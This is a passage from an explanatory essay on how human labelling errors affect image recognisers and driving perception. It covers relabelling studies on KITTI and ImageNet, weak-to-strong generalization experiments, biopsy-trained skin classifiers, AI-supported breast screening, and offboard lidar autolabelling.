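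The corrected labels can contain shared mistakes too. In the 2026 study, labellers saw a suggested category with each box. Compared with people who saw no suggestion, they were more likely to choose that category by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and 6.1 points for Cityscapes, but no more likely for KITTI. A statistical correction reduced the effect for kitchen objects to 7.2 points.

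### What the errors did to detectors

During training, a detector learns to treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so leaving a pedestrian unlabelled trains it to ignore people who look similar. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on KITTI's original and corrected labels using average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false boxes. Three of the detectors had been fine-tuned on KITTI. The other three were open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects named in a text prompt and learn from much broader datasets.

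| Detector | Fine-tuned on KITTI | Original labels | Corrected labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | No | 9.3 | 9.6 |

All three fine-tuned detectors score far higher than Grounding DINO on the original labels, but lower than it on the corrected ones. The fine-tuned detectors had apparently learned which objects KITTI's labellers leave out, and this raised their scores on the original labels. The corrected labels include objects in the "don't care" areas, so the table overstates the harm done by the labellers' mistakes. On Cityscapes, where the labels changed much less, all six detectors scored somewhat higher on the corrected labels.

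Detectors can also find people whom the labels omit. In the pedestrian study, 330 clearly recognisable people at least 25 pixels tall, including those in "don't care" areas, had missing or badly placed boxes. When Penquitt and colleagues accepted even the least confident predictions, one detector found 186 of these people and another found 260. But both detectors rarely predicted boxes for very small pedestrians, which the researchers attribute to a lack of small examples in the training data. We would expect this pattern if the network averages out scattered omissions and copies consistent ones.

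Other engineers relabelled the vehicles in 1,449 frames from KITTI three times, under different rules each time, and trained three types of detector on every version. When they tested the detectors on the more carefully drawn labels, each type did best after training on the version in which the labeller had marked every vehicle they could see. The engineers also tried only deleting the 612 boxes (about 8%) that didn't surround a real or visible vehicle. This helped two of the detectors but made the third slightly worse, perhaps because it had fewer boxes to learn from. Adding the missing vehicles therefore seems to have mattered more than deleting false boxes.

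### Can a student see past its teacher's errors?

The main reply is that a modern network doesn't learn only from the labels. If it has already trained on a huge number of images, it may have features that separate people from lamp posts quite cleanly. The true category is then easy to learn from those features, while the labellers' mistakes may follow no simple pattern in them. With a limited number of labels, the network may learn the true categories without learning most of the mistakes.

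Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large test of this idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. The test has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger, pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
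3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The accuracy of the copy in step 3 is the ceiling. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

It is 0 if the student is only as accurate as the teacher, and 1 if the student is as accurate as one trained on correct labels.

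In nearly all the experiments, the students outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the students typically recovered over 20% of the gap even from very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost nothing to over 40%. When predicting which of a chatbot's answers people prefer, they recovered only about 10%.

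The image experiment is the most relevant to perception systems. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The students used features from DINO, a method that trains networks on images without labels. Burns and colleagues froze these features and trained only a final layer on 40,000 of AlexNet's labels, then tested it on 10,000 other images. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the larger student.

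| Study | Student's features | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns and colleagues | DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Burns and colleagues | DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |
| Jeon and colleagues | DINO ViT-B/8 | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 61% |

This is better evidence than the language results in one respect, because the DINO networks had seen no category labels. A language model may have read people's correct answers to similar questions during its earlier training, which would make the truth artificially easy to recover. AlexNet's mistakes aren't random, so the students did more than average out noise. But they still fell short of what they could have done with correct labels.

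### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues expect the effect to disappear with unlimited data, because a student that simply fits the teacher's labels would eventually imitate the teacher perfectly. They saw signs of this in students with much weaker teachers, which often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes, sometimes before seeing all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

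A student also inherits more of its teacher's mistakes when it can easily predict them. In one experiment, the teacher used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. When trained instead on equally accurate labels with random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

In a more extreme test, every question included the teacher's answer, so the student could imitate the teacher just by copying it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

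Many human labelling errors could be easy to copy because they follow simple rules. For example, a detector can learn a labeller's habit of ignoring anyone under 25 pixels tall, however good its features are. Mistakes that depend on an odd combination of shadow, clothing and background are harder to predict, so a student is less likely to copy them. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but they warn that future models may be much better at imitating people than their students were at imitating small models.

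They also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The reward helps when the student's first guess is better than the label. If the student and the label both mistake a distant pedestrian for background, the reward will strengthen the mistake. Even with this method, the average share recovered was only about 5% when the question contained the teacher's answer.

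### Which errors does a student filter out?

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account for students that predict numbers and learn in a linear way, for instance by training a final layer on frozen features. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. In the simplest case, the student copies the first part in full and drops the rest:

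teacher's squared error = copied part + dropped part

student's squared error = copied part + *A*

Here *A* is the error the student would make even if it learned from correct labels. The student therefore beats its teacher whenever the part of the teacher's error that it doesn't inherit is larger than *A*.

In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. We would get these numbers if *A* were 2 and the teachers' error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student drops the large part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it drops the small part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the teachers'. An engineer who chooses labellers only by their accuracy may therefore not get the best student.

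In this account, richer features reduce *A* but can also let the student learn more of the teacher's mistakes. The student can still avoid some of these mistakes if training stops early. In the networks that Oliveira and Paquette analysed, a student stopped at the right time has learned the simpler components of the teacher's answers, while the more complex components of its own answers have barely changed from their starting values.

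Other theoretical work supports parts of this account. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a student that learned the relevant features in earlier training and a weak teacher whose labels bring them out. Because the analysis assumes the student has these features, it can't show whether a particular vision network does. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers that rely on shortcuts and finds that the student picks up less of the teacher's error if the two represent the shortcut features differently.

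A student's disagreement with its teacher can sometimes show how much the student has improved, even when there are no correct answers to check against. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. In Li and Cai's equations, this holds when *A* is 0, because the disagreement then equals the error the student has dropped. If *A* isn't 0, some of the disagreement may come from the student's own mistakes.

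Li and Cai prove that unlabelled examples can't show, in general, whether a student will do better than its teacher. Comparing several teachers shows how their errors differ, but not what error they share. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical teachers, students and unlabelled data, but one of the students does better than its teacher in the first situation and worse in the second. Some correct labels are needed to tell the situations apart. The number needed to choose between teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, not on how many features the student has, so a small set of carefully checked images could be enough.

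### When the teacher is on unfamiliar ground

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the teacher labelled the same kind of examples that it had learned from. Jeon and colleagues instead trained their teacher, AlexNet, on correct labels from one setting and had it label images from another. They then trained the student on those labels and tested it in the new setting.

| Images | What changed | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
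| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday photographs | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wild animals | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student's features were good enough to classify the wild animals with almost 95% accuracy, but with AlexNet's labels it was only three percentage points more accurate than its teacher. Across the three changed settings, it recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap, and on satellite images it was slightly worse than its teacher. When the researchers instead applied artificial corruption to everyday photographs, the student was worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds they tried. This is probably because a teacher makes more mistakes on unfamiliar data, and makes them consistently enough for the student to learn them. But students that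 classified product reviews written by unfamiliar reviewers recovered between 11% and 50% of the gap.

Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several teachers and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, although it had no correct labels to show which teacher that was. With three teachers, the average share of the gap recovered on the changed image sets rose to 16%. However, the method starts by training the student on examples where all the teachers agree, so if they all share a mistake, the student learns it first.

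People can face unfamiliar inputs too. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. Labellers who have worked only with European street scenes might mistake auto-rickshaws for small vans. If most of them did, a network trained on their labels could learn to call both vehicles vans, even if its features separated the two perfectly.

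## Do image recognisers outperform the people who labelled their data?

Random labelling errors tend to average out in training, but errors that labellers share don't, so we can't tell whether a particular image recogniser is better than its labellers without testing both on the same images. The best-known comparison used ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs from Flickr and search engines. In its annual competition, which began in 2010, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, from "cowboy boot" to individual breeds of dog.

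### One annotator against GoogLeNet

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compares two people with GoogLeNet, that year's winning network. Each photograph had one official label. The network and the people could each give five answers per photograph, and they were right if any answer matched the label. This top-five rule exists because a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a mouse, and the image alone doesn't show which object the label names.

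The two people chose their answers from a web page that listed all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs of each. They took about a minute per photograph on average.

| | Practice photographs | Test photographs | Person's error rate | GoogLeNet's error rate on the same photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

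GoogLeNet therefore lost to one person and beat the other. Almost half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not thinking of the right category, which is more a failure to learn a long list than a failure to see. The first annotator and GoogLeNet also went wrong in different ways:

| Cause of error | Share of GoogLeNet's 102 errors | Share of the first annotator's 76 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
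| Several objects in the photograph | 24% | 16% |
| Small or thin object | 21% | 0% |
| Colour or contrast filter | 13% | 0% |
| Toy, sketch, statue or shadow | 6% | 0% |
| Similar species or breeds | 7% | 37% |
| Unaware that the category existed | – | 24% |
| Too few example photographs | – | 5% |

The annotator correctly classified 72 of the photographs that GoogLeNet got wrong, and GoogLeNet correctly classified 46 of those that the annotator got wrong.

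In early 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues claimed in a paper's title to have surpassed human-level performance on ImageNet. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that the widely quoted human level was the first annotator's score. That score was based on 1,500 photographs and has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so a network that did slightly better had not clearly beaten even this one person.

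### Five people and several right answers

Shankar and colleagues objected to the usual scoring rules too. Allowing one answer and accepting only the original label is too strict, because one photograph labelled "picket fence" shows a wedding party in front of the fence, and an answer describing the party would be marked wrong. But allowing five answers is too lenient, because ImageNet has five categories of turtle, and a program that can't tell them apart can list all five and be marked correct. The researchers collected 182,597 different predictions that 72 networks had made about some 40,000 photographs, and three of the researchers judged whether each prediction was correct. Of the ImageNet photographs, 18.2% had more than one correct label. In their test, each network or person gave one answer, which was marked correct if it matched any of the correct labels.

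The five people who took the test also wrote the paper. They practised on 3,000 photographs, with extra drills on difficult groups such as terriers, and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. Their scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%. Three of them did better than the best network, which scored 95.5% and had also trained on a billion Instagram photographs. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, all five people scored at least 97%, and the network scored 95%.

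People made most of their errors on animals, especially dogs. But ImageNet's dog labels often come from the photographs' Flickr descriptions, which the dogs' owners often wrote. The owners knew the breed without judging it from the picture. A network that identifies dog breeds better than a trained annotator may therefore have learned from people who knew more than the annotator, and has not necessarily surpassed them.

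Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, scored two newer networks on the same 1,000 photographs.

| | All categories | Organisms | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of the five people | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Both networks beat the best person overall, which meets Cunningham's strong standard, but the person was still slightly ahead on objects. The networks' lead also depends partly on how the researchers corrected the answers. A panel examined all 676 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on a larger set of 20,000 photographs and discounted 298 of them because the network was right, the photograph was unclear or the official label was faulty. This raised ViT-3B's score on that set from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel reviewed only photographs that one of the two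 networks had got wrong, so it did not review the person's mistakes on other photographs. The person's score rose by only 0.1 points. This unequal review could easily explain ViT-3B's lead of 0.4 points. Greedy Soups' lead is more convincing, though it amounts to 12 photographs.

Neither network meets the super-strong standard, under which the machine must match whoever is right on each photograph. The five people labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from a newer collection, and all five mislabelled the same photograph only ten times. So for at least 99% of the ImageNet photographs, at least one person was right.

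### Did the networks learn ImageNet's mistakes?

Several teams have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers usually use to test their networks. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had five crowd workers judge the proposed labels for each of 24,889 photographs. It kept the official label for the rest because every network consulted agreed with it. This saved a lot of work, but any mistake that all the networks had learned would remain. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that annotators were almost as likely to accept a good network's answer as the official label.

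Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators go through all 50,000 photographs for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, a third of the photographs had several correct labels, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier paper from the same team (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), lets us estimate how many of these mistakes the networks copied. In the 625 categories it covers, only 86% of the official labels were correct. The predictions of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, matched 90% of the official labels, so it must have repeated some of the wrong ones.

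The annotators had rejected the official label and supplied a different one for 2,972 photographs. From the published scores, one can work out how often each model gave the rejected label and how often it gave a correct one:

| | Rejected official label | Correct new label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 61% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model | 38% | 38% |

These were test photographs, so EVA-02 presumably hadn't just memorised their labels. It seems to have learned a pattern of mistakes from similar training photographs, as we would expect if many of the errors are systematic. Some of the mistakes are also easy for anyone looking at the picture to make, which may be why GPT-4o made so many of them.

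The annotators then looked at these photographs again, with the official label, their own label and two models' answers shown anonymously. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. GPT-4o could evidently correct trained annotators, who were more careful than ordinary crowd workers, although it was wrong in many of the other cases. Volkov and colleagues conclude from their experience that a language model alone now labels better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either. They acknowledge that the suggestions may have swayed the annotators.

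### How good are current models?

General-purpose models that handle both images and text still score lower than specialised networks on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 at 77.6% on the new labels and EVA-02, a specialised network, at 91.4%. They give no human score, and one would mean little because people made the labels.

Other tests from 2025 and 2026 gave very different results. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models came close to or exceeded human performance at reading text in images, but were further behind at recognising and counting objects. In *LAION-C* (2025), the best models far outperformed the best person on some kinds of distorted photograph, such as those partly covered with stickers.

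*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) contains only tasks that the researchers had confirmed people could solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% at telling similar things apart, 66.7% at recognising what an image shows and 58.0% at reading text. More than a third of the tasks remained unsolved after three attempts each. The tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) require looking repeatedly, for instance to count separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of the six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 tasks.

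The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. If researchers keep only tasks that people can solve, people will score close to 100% and a machine can at best match them. Such a test can reveal weaknesses that an average over ordinary photographs would hide, but it can't show how often the machine succeeds where people fail. One model's scores also vary a lot, so a single verdict on whether machines see better than people would be misleading.

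### Networks against their own labellers

Unlike the tests above, *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares networks directly with the people whose labels they learned from. The study used CIFAR-N, which adds three new labels from crowd workers to each small training photograph in CIFAR-10. The researchers trained networks on the crowd labels for 40,000 photographs. For another 10,000, they scored both the networks' answers and the crowd labels against CIFAR-10's original labels.

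| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Crowd workers, three sets of labels | 81.9%, 82.4% and 82.8% |
| Network with ordinary training | 85.0% |
| Networks with 12 training methods meant for noisy labels | 84.5% to 90.0% |

Every network was more accurate than the labels it learned from. The best one reduced the error rate from about 18% to 10%, and even ordinary training produced a small gain. Real people made these labelling errors, so the result is stronger evidence than the experiments in which researchers changed labels at random.

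However, people also made the original labels, under better conditions. The experiment therefore shows that a network trained on hurried labels can predict careful labels better than the hurried labellers can. It can't show that a network detects anything the careful labellers missed, because any answer that differed from their labels would count as a mistake.

The networks meet the weak standard, since they beat the average crowd label. We can't tell whether they meet the strong one, because each "human" in the table is a set of labels from many workers, and the best worker may have been much more accurate than 83%. It is also doubtful that they meet the medium standard. If the three labels for each photograph had independent errors, at least two would be correct for about 92% of photographs, so a majority vote would beat the best network. Workers share some mistakes, which would lower that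 figure.

Liu and colleagues also found that the networks tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when they had different designs or were trained on different sets of crowd labels, while people's mistakes varied more. People were less accurate than the networks overall, but more accurate on images where the networks had low confidence. A simple method of combining people with a network did better than people alone, a network alone or two networks together.

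### Boxes around road users

A perception system for driving has to locate objects as well as name them. Nowak, Cyranka and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Noise Is There in Labels Generated by Humans?*, had 10 labellers draw boxes on each of 630 images of road scenes. The boxes drawn by neural networks were closer to the human consensus than those of any single labeller.

Suppose that the consensus is the average of the ten boxes, that the labellers are equally accurate and that all errors are independent. Let σ² be the variance of a labeller's error in placing one edge of a box, and τ² the variance of a network's. The average squared distances from the consensus are then

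labeller: 0.9σ²

network: τ² + 0.1σ²

The labeller's figure is below σ² because the average includes the labeller's own box. The network is closer to the consensus only if τ² is less than 0.8σ², so under these assumptions a network that does better in this comparison is more accurate than the labellers.

The result is less informative if the labellers share a habit, such as drawing boxes 3 pixels too wide, because a network that drew a perfect box would then lose points. If we accept the consensus as the right answer, the networks meet the strong standard, because they beat even the best labeller. They can't beat the medium standard in this test, because the pooled answer is itself the reference.

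In a second test, Nowak and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the boxes with labels from two driving datasets, Waymo's and nuImages. People and networks saw only single camera images, but those labels draw on several sensors and on sequences of images, so they can correct mistakes that everyone makes with a single picture. The networks again did better than the people. If they were trained on labels from the same datasets, they may also have had an advantage from having learned those datasets' conventions, such as how tightly to draw a box. A proper test of the medium standard would pool the labellers' boxes and score the result against these better labels.

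Labellers with more information also disagree with each other. For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), 12 experienced labellers redrew three-dimensional boxes in five Waymo lidar recordings, producing three sets of labels for each recording. The labellers' boxes matched less closely than the researchers had expected, and the researchers judged their system's automatic labels to be about as good. Like a labeller, the system can use the whole recording afterwards, so this result doesn't show what a car could recognise as it drives.

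### What these tests leave out

People in the ImageNet tests had far more time to identify an object than a driver has. The five people in the 2020 study took a median of 26 seconds per photograph and up to 40 minutes for a hard one, so their scores don't show how a network compares with someone who has half a second to look.

A photograph also removes most of what a driver knows about a scene, such as whether a child ran behind a van a moment ago. Even within a photograph, people rely on context. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of recognising a mostly hidden quill from a few feathers near someone's hand. ImageNet scores also require only one correct object per photograph, while a car must recognise every road user in its way. Volkov and colleagues cut out each labelled object and tested EVA-02, but no people, on the pieces. The model's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%, partly because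 many objects were small and partly because their surroundings were gone.

Still images contain no motion, but a driver needs to judge whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) reports a test of judging how objects move and what people intend. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57%, while people averaged about 91%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may now be smaller.

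Finally, accuracy counts every mistake equally. Vasudevan and colleagues classed 36% of Greedy Soups' remaining mistakes as major, meaning that someone who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. One of ViT-3B's major mistakes was calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. On the 1,000 shared photographs, Greedy Soups made 14 mistakes, of which about five would be major at that rate, and the best person made 26. Nobody graded the person's mistakes. If they were all minor, such as confusing two similar breeds of dog, and a major mistake did *c* times as much harm as a minor one, the network's total harm would be 9 + 5*c* and the person's would be 26. The person would then do less harm whenever *c* was above 3.4, despite making almost twice as many mistakes.

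## What can training signals other than human labels add?

To correct the mistakes that most labellers share, engineers need a training signal that can contradict the labellers. They can use labels from someone with better information, such as a pathologist who has examined the tissue. They can also measure the scene, wait to see what happens next, or let the system act in a simulator and score the consequences.

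### Opinions against biopsies

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) measured the difference between agreeing with human judgement and being correct. The study used 804 photographs, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles, all diagnosed by biopsy. An average of 21 German dermatologists judged each photograph, and their majority verdict matched the biopsy for 527 of them, or about 66%.

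The researchers then trained two versions of the same kind of network, one on the majority verdicts and one on the biopsy results. They tested both on 384 of the photographs, always leaving the test photographs out of training. The majority was right about 250 of these, or 65.1%.

| | Trained on dermatologists' verdicts | Trained on biopsies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with dermatologists' verdicts | 75.0% | 64.5% |
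| Accuracy against biopsies | 64.2% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy where the dermatologists were right | about 80% | about 79% |
| Accuracy where the dermatologists were wrong | about 35% | about 63% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the published figures because there are only two possible answers, so a network that disagrees with a wrong verdict must be right. The two networks did equally well on the photographs that the dermatologists had judged correctly. Almost all the difference comes from the photographs they had misjudged, where the imitating network repeated about 65% of the dermatologists' mistakes and the biopsy-trained one repeated about 37%.

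With 21 opinions per photograph, voting had probably removed most of the random errors, leaving mainly mistakes that dermatologists share. The imitating network copied their tendency to raise false alarms. It and the majority vote each classified 41% of the harmless moles in the test as melanomas, compared with 28% for the biopsy-trained network. Cunningham's medium standard compares a machine with people's pooled answer. The imitating network narrowly fails it, and the biopsy-trained network passes easily.

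If Hekler and colleagues had tested the networks only against the dermatologists' judgements, the worse network would have looked better by ten percentage points. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* reports a similar problem with networks that look for hardened plaque on dental X-rays, where the full harm from wrong training labels appeared only when the test labels were accurate.

The skin study is small, and its dermatologists saw only photographs, without the patients' histories. Its cases were also unusually hard, because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious. This selection is a general weakness of biopsy labels. If every doctor thinks a melanoma is a harmless mole, nobody takes a sample, and the case never enters the training set with the correct label. Biopsy labels also still depend on human judgement, since a pathologist has to interpret the tissue, though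 judging cells is more reliable than judging a photograph.

### Asking the patient instead

Patients may have better information than the radiologists who read their X-rays. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, but patients with the same grade can be in very different amounts of pain. In a 2021 study, Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses the study as an attempt to reduce unequal treatment.

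Black patients in the study reported more pain than white patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of this gap, and the network's predictions for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the standard grades leave out. Training on those grades would not have rewarded the network for detecting it. The result also depended on a training set that included patients of different races and incomes.

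A pain score is still a noisy human label, because two people with the same knee condition may describe their pain differently. If these differences are unrelated to anything in the X-ray, they average out. But if one group of patients consistently understates its pain, and the network can recognise that group from the X-ray, it can learn to understate their pain too. The network also learns to predict pain rather than joint damage. Pain may well be the better guide to who needs a knee replacement, but people have to decide which of the two to measure.

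### Does this help in breast screening?

The strongest evidence from medical practice comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast screening programme to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, Transpara software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The radiologists could also use the software's findings as they read.

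The first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later results of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% less reading work for the radiologists using AI.

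Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. There were 12% fewer with AI support, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse, and it did. The share of cancers that screening caught rose by 6.7 percentage points, with no loss in the share of healthy women it correctly cleared.

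Developers usually train breast-screening software on scans with outcomes confirmed by biopsy or later examination, so it can learn signs that radiologists overlook. But the MASAI trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the training labels. It also tested radiologists working with software, not software alone.

Interval cancers offer a more direct test, because radiologists had cleared the earlier scans. Some of these tumours weren't yet visible on those scans. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 429 women to separate such cases from oversights. In the comparison of software versions, the version that MASAI used gave the highest risk score to 45% of interval cancers, so the software can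 flag cancers that radiologists missed. A newer version gave that score to more of the cancers that screening had found (93.5%, up from 87.1%) but to no more of the interval cancers. This may be because most of the cancers available for training are ones that radiologists noticed.

### Labelling a street with hindsight

Lidar on a vehicle measures distances without relying on human judgement. It doesn't show where one object ends and the next begins, or what the objects are. A single scan also captures only the side of another car that faces the sensor, but later scans fill in the rest as the two vehicles pass each other.

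*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* describes how Waymo's researchers used this to label recordings automatically after a drive:

1. A network finds objects in each frame, using a few neighbouring frames as well.
2. A tracking program links the boxes that belong to the same object over time.
3. The system collects all the lidar points from each object, correcting for the movement of Waymo's own car.
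4. It decides from the object's whole path whether the object moved. For vehicles, this is right more than 99% of the time.
5. For a parked car, it merges the points from every frame and draws one box. For a moving object, it draws a new box in each frame, based on the frames before and after it.

Hindsight clearly improves accuracy. When the system refined its boxes for moving vehicles using only the current frame, 58.0% of the boxes met a strict accuracy standard. This rose to 63.6% with two more frames on either side and to 65.8% with the whole recording.

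The researchers compared the system with experienced labellers, using Waymo's published labels as the reference. The labellers scored 86.5 on average precision, the usual measure, and the system scored 85.4. When boxes had to match the reference more closely, the labellers led by 60.5 to 56.9, mostly because the system misjudged heights. Under the same strict rule, the system led by 87.6 to 86.3 when the boxes were compared from above, where height doesn't matter.

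Two years later, *DetZero* (2023) repeated the comparison with an improved system that scored 3.8 points higher than the average labeller on the usual measure. It was apparently the first automatic labeller to outscore the average human. But according to *DetZero*, the human labellers had relabelled single frames, while the system and the people who made the reference labels could use many. The labellers may have scored lower because they lacked the extra information that hindsight is meant to provide.

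Engineers can pass this advantage on to a network that has to work in real time. If the tracker links a half-hidden pedestrian to later frames, after they have stepped into the open, the early frame gets the right label. The real-time network can then learn to recognise half-hidden pedestrians from that early frame alone.

Waymo's researchers tested the value of automatic labels by training a network that processes one frame at a time. With human labels for a tenth of the recordings, it scored 64.3. When the automatic system labelled the other nine-tenths, the score rose to 70.0, close to the 71.2 the network reached with human labels for all the recordings. For recordings from a different setting, where the network had no human labels to learn from, automatic labels raised the score from 59.4 to 64.2.

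So the automatic labels were almost as useful as human ones. One reason they weren't better is that the system had learned to draw boxes from human labels. Hindsight corrects mistakes caused by a poor view at one moment, but it doesn't change the labellers' conventions or help with an object that the system doesn't detect in any frame. DetZero's labels included fewer distant pedestrians than the human labels did, and human labellers already tend to miss distant pedestrians.

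### Why copying a driver goes wrong

Recorded driving gives a planner the path that a person took. Copying that path creates a problem that copying labels doesn't, because a steering mistake changes the situation the car faces next, while a mistake in labelling one image doesn't affect the next image. People mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. If a network trained on them steers slightly wrong, the car enters a situation that is rarer in the training data, where the network is more likely to make another mistake and steer further off course.

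Suppose a network trained to imitate a demonstrator makes a mistake in a fraction ε of its decisions in situations that the demonstrator visited. The computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that over *T* decisions, its expected number of mistakes can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as ε*T*².

The square appears because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Say the network has a chance ε of going wrong at each decision and never recovers once it has. The chance that it has gone wrong by decision *t* is roughly ε*t*. Adding this up over the whole drive gives

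expected cost ≈ ε(1 + 2 + … + *T*) ≈ ε*T*²/2

The general limit is twice as high because the mistakes might all come at the start, when they do the most damage.

For example, take a network that makes ten decisions a second and goes wrong once in 10,000 decisions.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Expected bad decisions if it recovers at once | Expected bad decisions if it never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
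| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 0.1 | 48 |

When the drive is ten times as long, the expected total error is ten times as high for the network that recovers and almost a hundred times as high for the one that doesn't. Real systems fall in between, since a car that drifts a little can often correct itself. A high score on recorded human driving is therefore weak evidence of how well the network will do once it is steering.

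Ross and Bagnell later developed one remedy with Geoffrey Gordon, in which the network drives and the demonstrator is asked what they would do in the situations it reaches. The network learns to recover, but it still learns only what the demonstrator would do.

### Adding a penalty for crashing

Waymo researchers tried a different remedy. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips. Their network drove through these clips in a simulator, where it received a penalty for getting too close to other road users:

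penalty = 1 − *d* if the gap *d* is less than 1 metre, otherwise 0

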